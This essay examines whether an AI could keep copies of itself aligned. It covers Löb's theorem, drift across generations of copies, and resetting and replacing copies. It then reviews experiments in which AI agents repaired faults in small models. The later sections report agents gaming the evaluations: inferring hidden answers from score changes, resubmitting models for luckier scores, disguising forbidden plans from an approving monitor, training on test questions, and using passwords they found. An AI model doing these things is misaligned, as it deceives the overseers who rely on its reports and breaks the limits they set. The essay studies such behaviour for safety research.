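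Suppose the parent has a goal G, written as a formula, and acts only when it can prove that the action achieves G. Its proofs use a set of axioms and rules, T. It is thinking of building a copy that follows the same rule with a proof system S. The parent won't be there to check each of the copy's actions, so it needs to know in advance that they will all achieve G. It knows that the copy will take an action only if S proves that the action achieves G. So for every statement φ of the form "this action achieves G", the parent must be able to prove

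if S proves φ, then φ is true.

Whether it can do so depends on how S compares with T. Suppose first that they are the same, so the copy reasons exactly as the parent does. Then the parent has to prove, for each φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", while using T itself. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules this out. In words, if a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", then it can already prove φ. In symbols, with □φ standing for "T proves φ":

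if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

To trust an equally strong copy, the parent must be able to prove that its own proof system, T, is reliable about every action, including bad ones. Let φ be "melting down the factory achieves G", where G is the parent's goal. If T can prove that any T-proof of φ would be correct, then by Löb's theorem T proves φ, and the parent concludes that it should melt down the factory. The same goes for every other action, so the parent could prove that anything achieves its goal, and its proofs would be worthless. If T is sound, it therefore can't prove its own reliability for every statement.

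Now suppose that the copy reasons in a system S and the parent in a stronger system T, which consists of S plus the axiom "if S proves φ, then φ is true" for each statement φ. The parent can vouch for the copy because the statements it needs are among its axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since it concerns what a system can prove about its own proofs, and here the parent is using T to reason about proofs in S. The copy can't vouch for its parent, or even for itself.

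In this setting, a parent can therefore trust a weaker copy more easily than an equal or stronger successor. A parent at level ten can vouch for a copy at level nine, which can vouch for one at level eight, and so on until no levels are left after ten generations. But the parent can build any number of level-nine copies directly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored ways to avoid this descent but found none that fully solved the problem.

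"Weaker" here means having a weaker proof system, which most real copies would not have. A copy with the same axioms but less time to search for proofs has the same proof system as its parent. The parent could still supervise the copy by checking each proof it produces, but that would not let it trust the copy in advance.

The formal result also assumes that both agents start with G already written down, which avoids the parent's main difficulty. A parent that can't state its learned goal has nothing to put in place of G. Language models also don't choose their actions by proving things. Even if one did, the parent would need a proof that the copy's network follows the rule, and nobody can prove this about a large trained network. The narrower lesson that still applies is that reasoning about a weaker system avoids a logical obstacle that arises when reasoning about an equal.

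### Chains of copies

Even without any logical obstacle, small changes accumulate when copies make copies. Suppose each generation makes a different decision from its own maker in 2 percent of cases, and that the changes are independent and never cancel. After n generations, the share of decisions on which a copy still agrees with the original parent is

0.98ⁿ,

which is about 82 percent for n = 10. Copies that the parent makes directly all agree with it 98 percent of the time. For a fleet that makes a million decisions a day, this is the difference between about 20,000 departures from the parent's choices and more than 180,000. The copies also drift apart from each other. Two copies at the ends of separate ten-generation chains would agree on about 67 percent of decisions, compared with 96 percent for two direct copies.

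The result depends on each generation's changes being independent. If every generation changed the same 2 percent of borderline decisions in the same way, agreement would stay at 98 percent however long the chain was. If each generation changed a different 2 percent, agreement would fall to 80 percent. Where a decision has only two options, a second change restores the original choice, and agreement would be about 83 percent.

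Chains can also do worse than the formula predicts if some copies make more copies of themselves than others do. Suppose that 1 copy in 100 has drifted and makes three copies in each generation while the others make two, and that its descendants do the same. After ten generations, its descendants make up about 37 percent of the newest copies, even though nobody chose this trait. Direct copying avoids this because only the parent makes copies.

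Long chains are usually avoidable. Duplicating a file doesn't change it, so a parent could distill one small worker and duplicate it 10,000 times with only one generation of change. The 2 percent loss occurs only when a generation compresses, retrains or rewrites its copy. Even if the parent couldn't make all the copies itself, and instead made ten that each made ten more, and so on, the fourth generation would have 10,000 copies with about 92 percent agreement.

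The forum post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* compares a sequence of optimizers, each of which creates the next, to a game of telephone in which the message gets worse at every step. The post suggests that systems of middling competence are the most dangerous. A very weak system can't build another goal-seeking system, and a very strong one can build it properly or see that it shouldn't, but a system in between can build one without being able to control it. The author added a note in 2023 calling the post confused, particularly its advice to avoid such systems altogether, but the point about middling competence doesn't depend on that advice. If this point is right, the weaker copies are less suited than the parent to making further copies, and the parent has good reason to do all the copying itself.

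### Freezing, resetting and replacing

A parent AI can guard against drift by keeping its copies from changing. It can freeze their weights so that their work doesn't alter their goals, clear their records periodically, and replace any copy that misbehaves with a new one from the stored file. Human developers already do much of this with their own models, which typically run with fixed weights and start each conversation with no record of the previous one.

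Freezing a copy's weights prevents them from shifting and keeps the parent's tests valid. A copy that keeps learning gradually becomes one that nobody has tested, so the long series of clean tests needed to check for rare failures would have to start again. A frozen copy's context can still override its goal, because the copy can follow the pattern of its own record. Resetting the context deals with that, but neither measure corrects misjudgment, and a copy that can't learn will repeat the same misjudgment every time.

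The cost of a reset is whatever the copy had learned about its job. Suppose it takes a fresh copy c hours to become useful again, and that the share of its work that drift wastes grows by a for each hour since the last reset. If the parent resets it every T hours, the average loss per hour is about

c/T + aT/2,

which is smallest when T = √(2c/a). With c = 2 hours and a = 0.25 percentage points, the best interval is 40 hours, and the parent loses about 10 percent of the copy's output, half to relearning and half to drift. If drift grows four times as fast, the best interval falls to 20 hours and the loss doubles to 20 percent. The calculation is useful only when drift does gradual and reversible damage. When a single bad decision could be permanent, the parent would reset much more often and accept the cost.

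The copy could limit what is lost by writing notes for its replacement. But if the copy's goals have drifted, its notes will reflect that, and Menon and colleagues found that capable models often continue the drift when given such a record. Notes about the state of the factory, such as which machine needs oil, are fairly safe, but notes about the factory's goals are riskier, so the parent would want to write those itself.

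Learning is harder to replace. The copy that has learned to tell from the motor's sound which coils of wire will snap may not be able to put that knowledge into notes. The parent could collect the records of all its copies, train one new version on them, test it, and replace the whole fleet. It would have to check one change of weights instead of 10,000, and it could stop the training early if the new version's goals started to shift. But an undetected fault in that version would reach every copy on the same day, and the copies would learn nothing new between updates.

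## Experiments in which AI systems corrected other models

To repair or update its copies, a parent AI has to deliberately change a trained model's behavior without damaging the rest of the model. Researchers have had strong AI systems try this on other models, which is the closest anyone has come to directly testing the optimistic argument. In each case, people chose what to change and how to measure it.

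### From AI judges to AI researchers

An early example of AI feedback in training is *Constitutional AI*, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They wrote a short list of principles and had a language model use them to criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests. After fine-tuning the model on the rewritten answers, they had it compare pairs of answers and pick the one that fit the principles better. These choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness as the training signal, although people still judged helpfulness.

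Training on a model's verdicts has since become common. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. In this kind of work the AI supplies judgments within a procedure that people designed, but more recent experiments also let the AI design the training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes away faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias with very little human help. The agent did better than methods that don't adapt as they go.

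### Ten faults in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Model to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
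| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
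| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

The models have between 2 and 7 billion weights and are far less capable than Opus 4.8, so the experiment has the strong trainer and weak student that the optimistic argument assumes. For each fault, the researchers chose a model that clearly had it.

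After four agents had surveyed the published research, five others worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in writing, and submit the code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results, but they could not use benchmark data or any training text written by themselves or by another stronger model.

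Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark b on which a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap that a method closed is

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b),

where the baseline is the model's score before training. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of only 40 percent, and one that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero.

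Chen and colleagues then ran three more checks. They tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents did not know about, which measured the same fault in new material. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke the fault over several turns and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. They also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

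The agents improved all ten models. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, they closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on the larger models and lowered the Petri rating in almost every comparison.

### How complete the repairs were

The repairs probably made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but their tests were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. A parent that repaired its copies this way might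 get workers that are more honest but worse at following instructions.

A high benchmark score also didn't guarantee a large change in open-ended behavior. On deception, the winning method closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks, but its Petri rating in three-turn audits fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, and a method from the middle of the rankings did just as well in the audit. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but methods in the middle of the rankings already achieved most of that drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may produce only limited general improvement, or that such small models may be near their limit.

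Methods that agents developed on a single benchmark transferred poorly to others. One team's winning method against prompt injection closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the benchmark it had worked with, but 2.0 percent and minus 11.9 percent on two others, so it made the model worse on one of them. Three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their average changes were close to zero on the benchmarks they had not seen. The agents were highly capable and succeeded at what the researchers measured, but the benchmarks they worked with were too narrow a measure of the fault.

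Refusing more requests was another way to score well without fixing the fault. In two larger runs, teams of 12 agents worked for a week on ten kinds of harmful behavior at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests noticeably more often than the original. In the 32-billion run, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed this check, including the highest-scoring one, at 48.0. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Both runs still improved all ten behaviors, and fixing one rarely made another much worse.

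### How the fixes worked

The agents could not teach by example, so they mostly built the training material from the student's own answers. Gemma-2-2B, for example, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may say Sydney if someone pressures it or asks it to continue a passage that makes that claim. The winning method was to ask the model factual questions without pressure and train it to give the same answers under pressure.

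The obvious danger is that the model learns to ignore or contradict anything added to a question, including legitimate instructions. To prevent this, the agent made pairs of prompts that were identical except that the planted statement was true in one and false in the other. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it would fail if it always objected. Contrasting cases like these are the standard remedy for goal misgeneralization. The strong trainer thought of the right ones itself, although the best human proposal for the same fault also included similar ones.

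The kind of training mattered more than the data, at least for sycophancy. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on examples, they closed at most 6.0 percent of the gap. Adding a KL term that pulls the student toward a frozen copy of the original model raised this to 18.7 percent, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4 percent. Three quarters of the methods in the unrestricted run also altered activations, typically to push the frozen copy away from sycophancy and make it a better teacher. White-box access seems to have helped repair a known fault, whereas it barely helped the auditing agent find an unknown one. The sycophancy results come from one model, with a single run for each condition.

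In these fixes, the student usually had the desired behavior already but failed to show it under pressure, so the repair extended that behavior to more situations. The same may be possible for a copy that has its parent's weights and whose goal has merely been overridden, but a small network distilled from a different base may have no such behavior to extend.

The ban on teaching by example also makes the experiment's task harder than a parent's. A parent could train a weaker copy on its own answers, and if the two shared a base model, this might pass on traits that don't appear in the text, as happened in the experiments with number lists.

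### Why it isn't a contest with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had published on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which the study's team then carried out. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. According to Anthropic, the human ideas closed an average of 20 percent of the gap on deception, and the agents' methods closed an average of 85 percent.

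The study doesn't present this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas with more time and resources. The agents took several hours to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that repeated attempts helped them more than better first ideas did.

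Each agent in those attempts cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of chips for training. By comparison, one idea from a human could cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

The agents also relied on research by people. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used a version of one published technique. In runs with no internet access, their best score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent without the survey of earlier research, although each figure comes from one run. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference, perhaps because they could already find most of what they needed in the literature.

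### A trainer slightly weaker than its student

In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, and the early Opus scores 158. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and the researchers measured all ten faults with Petri. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

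This is a striking result for so few examples, but the early Opus had already had some training on alignment-related data. The agent also worked directly on the audit that provided the final score, and that audit covered only ten faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, so the result provides little evidence about stabilizing a goal.

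The experiment suggests that a trainer does not need to be smarter than its student to fix this kind of fault. That is encouraging for a parent, which would be much more capable than its copies. But it also weakens the claim that the gap in ability is the deciding factor, since Sonnet 5 came close to Anthropic's own result without being more capable than its student.

### Training small models to do a job

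A parent also needs its copies to be good at their work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights into useful ones. An agent has ten hours and one high-end chip to improve a model on one of seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, writing, health advice and calling software tools. The researchers compared the resulting models with the versions released by the models' developers.

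*TrainExplorer* (2026) includes more recent scores and introduces a team of agents that plans its training from published papers and changes one thing at a time.

| Who trained the model | Overall score | Calling software tools | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 7.5 |
| TrainExplorer's agents, running GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 11.4 |
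| The models' developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 29.2 |

The figures are averages over four base models, and the overall score gives more weight to tests on which the developers' training helped least. The early agents' progress looks smaller given that, in Rank and colleagues' results, the base models scored 18.1 with no further training when they were shown a few worked examples.

The agents beat the developers on tool use, a narrow skill that is easy to score, but were far behind on competition mathematics. The developers were also trying to make a good general assistant, whereas each agent trained a model for a single test. These results are fairly encouraging for a parent that wants a worker for one repetitive job, because its situation is closer to the agents'. But the tests measure skill, and a copy can become very good at its job without wanting what its parent wants.

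How an agent's work is organized can matter as much as which model it uses. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 with a general-purpose coding tool and 39.0 as part of TrainExplorer, which put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents left to themselves tended to keep adjusting their first idea instead of trying a different kind of training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trains agents on large numbers of such tasks, so scores will probably keep rising.

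### When the teacher is weaker

Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which a weak model's answers train a stronger one. The student often did better than its teacher instead of just learning the teacher's mistakes, because it already knew a good deal about the task and the imperfect answers were enough to show it what the task was. With an extra term in the training loss that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers, a model at the level of GPT-2 could train GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The results were much poorer for predicting which chat answers people prefer.

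The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, PGR is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion. On chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved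 the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

In both weak-to-strong training and the repairs in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the trainer mainly brings out something the student already has. A parent training weaker copies of itself avoids the problem Burns and colleagues were trying to solve, because it doesn't need to worry that its answers are worse than the student's. But it has the earlier problem of finding out which answers express its goals.

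### Trainers that gamed the score

In nearly all of these experiments, some agents tried to raise the score without doing the intended work. Wen and colleagues had put the correct answers out of the agents' reach, but the agents could still see how their predictions scored. They flipped their least certain predictions one at a time and inferred the right answers from whether the score rose. They also ran coding solutions to check them, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. On mathematics they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on chat preferences they kept training from whichever random variation had scored best. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched them, agents found new ones.

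Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts in their main experiment, including the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 (2.4 percent). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Only resubmitting ever worked, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined cheating might have gone unnoticed.

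Agents on PostTrainBench trained on the test questions, downloaded the developers' finished model instead of training their own, and used passwords for paid AI services that they happened to find. In a handful of preliminary runs for *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents that trained models under few restrictions cheated four times out of five. An instruction to keep a log ended the obvious cheating in all three further runs but lowered accuracy by about 8 percent.

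A parent that sends instances of itself to train its copies could have the same trouble. An instance can chase the score it was given even if it shares the parent's weights, and the agents that did so here were among the most capable of their time. The parent would need to hide some of its tests from its instances and check their methods, much as the researchers did.

### A named fault and an unstated goal

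People did the hardest parts of these experiments. They decided that sycophancy was a fault, defined it, found models that had it, and selected several benchmarks that measured it in different ways. Chen and colleagues first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later replaced "reliably" with "well-characterized", which describes what they tested more accurately.

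With this setup, the agents didn't need to know their own goals. An agent could have made a model less sycophantic while being sycophantic itself. The results provide no evidence for premise 1, that the parent knows its own goals. They are better evidence for part of premise 3, because they show that a strong system can check and correct faults for which it has a good test. The paper clip parent could use the same methods to stop its copies from lying about how many clips they made. It could use them to make the copies like bending metal only if it already knew that it wanted this and had enough different tests to catch a copy that bends metal only when watched.

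Naming the fault seems to explain much of the difference in results, since the AI investigator in the auditing experiments had no such help and often failed. But the two sets of experiments used different systems, so they aren't directly comparable.

### Errors that nobody notices

Human developers may want AI systems to do much of alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this could go badly even if the AI systems are honest. They are concerned about *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding whether a set of tests covers every important way a system could fail.

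*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, focuses on the danger that automated alignment research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems catch. The developers would then release a misaligned system while believing it was safe. The paper separates this danger from two others, in which AI researchers sabotage the work or fail to find a solution and know that they have failed. Individually correct results can also add up to an overconfident conclusion. If a safety argument needs 20 independent findings and each is 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36 percent.

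They give four reasons why the problem may be worse when AI systems do the research than when people do. Each looks different if the AI is working for itself and its students are weaker.

Training or selection removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so optimization pressure favors the ones they miss. For example, keeping the best-looking work favors undetected cheating. A parent AI would have this problem as much as a human developer would.

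AI systems may make mistakes that no human colleague would, and this unfamiliarity is a problem for people. A stronger AI should find the mistakes of its weaker copies much more familiar. But familiarity can also hide a mistake, such as a flaw that a copy inherited from the stronger AI.

Arguments that people can't evaluate should be the smallest problem for the parent AI, because it can follow the reasoning of a weaker copy and probably that of another instance of itself. It would lose this advantage if it tried to align a stronger successor.

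*Correlated errors* would be worse for the parent than for a human developer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems with the same weights, data and training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain error one time in five. If their misses are independent, all three miss it about once in 125 times, but if they always miss the same errors, all three miss it one time in five. A developer can add human reviewers or a model from another company. A parent that trusts only itself has no outside check, and if it consulted other AI systems, it would be relying on judges whose goals it doesn't know.

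What counts as a fuzzy task also changes when a parent model judges by its own standards. Mistakes about human values don't matter to its project, because it isn't trying to satisfy them. But its verdicts may not match its own learned goal. Its judgment would then be systematically flawed by its own standard, and no benchmark would reveal this unless the parent built one.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train AI systems to do fuzzy tasks reliably. The two main approaches they see are training on tasks that people can check, in the hope that the skill generalizes, and using scalable oversight to judge the fuzzy tasks directly. A parent AI could use either approach, and it should be better than people at overseeing weaker copies. Generalization is riskier for it, because it must decide which easily checked tasks resemble the fuzzy ones.
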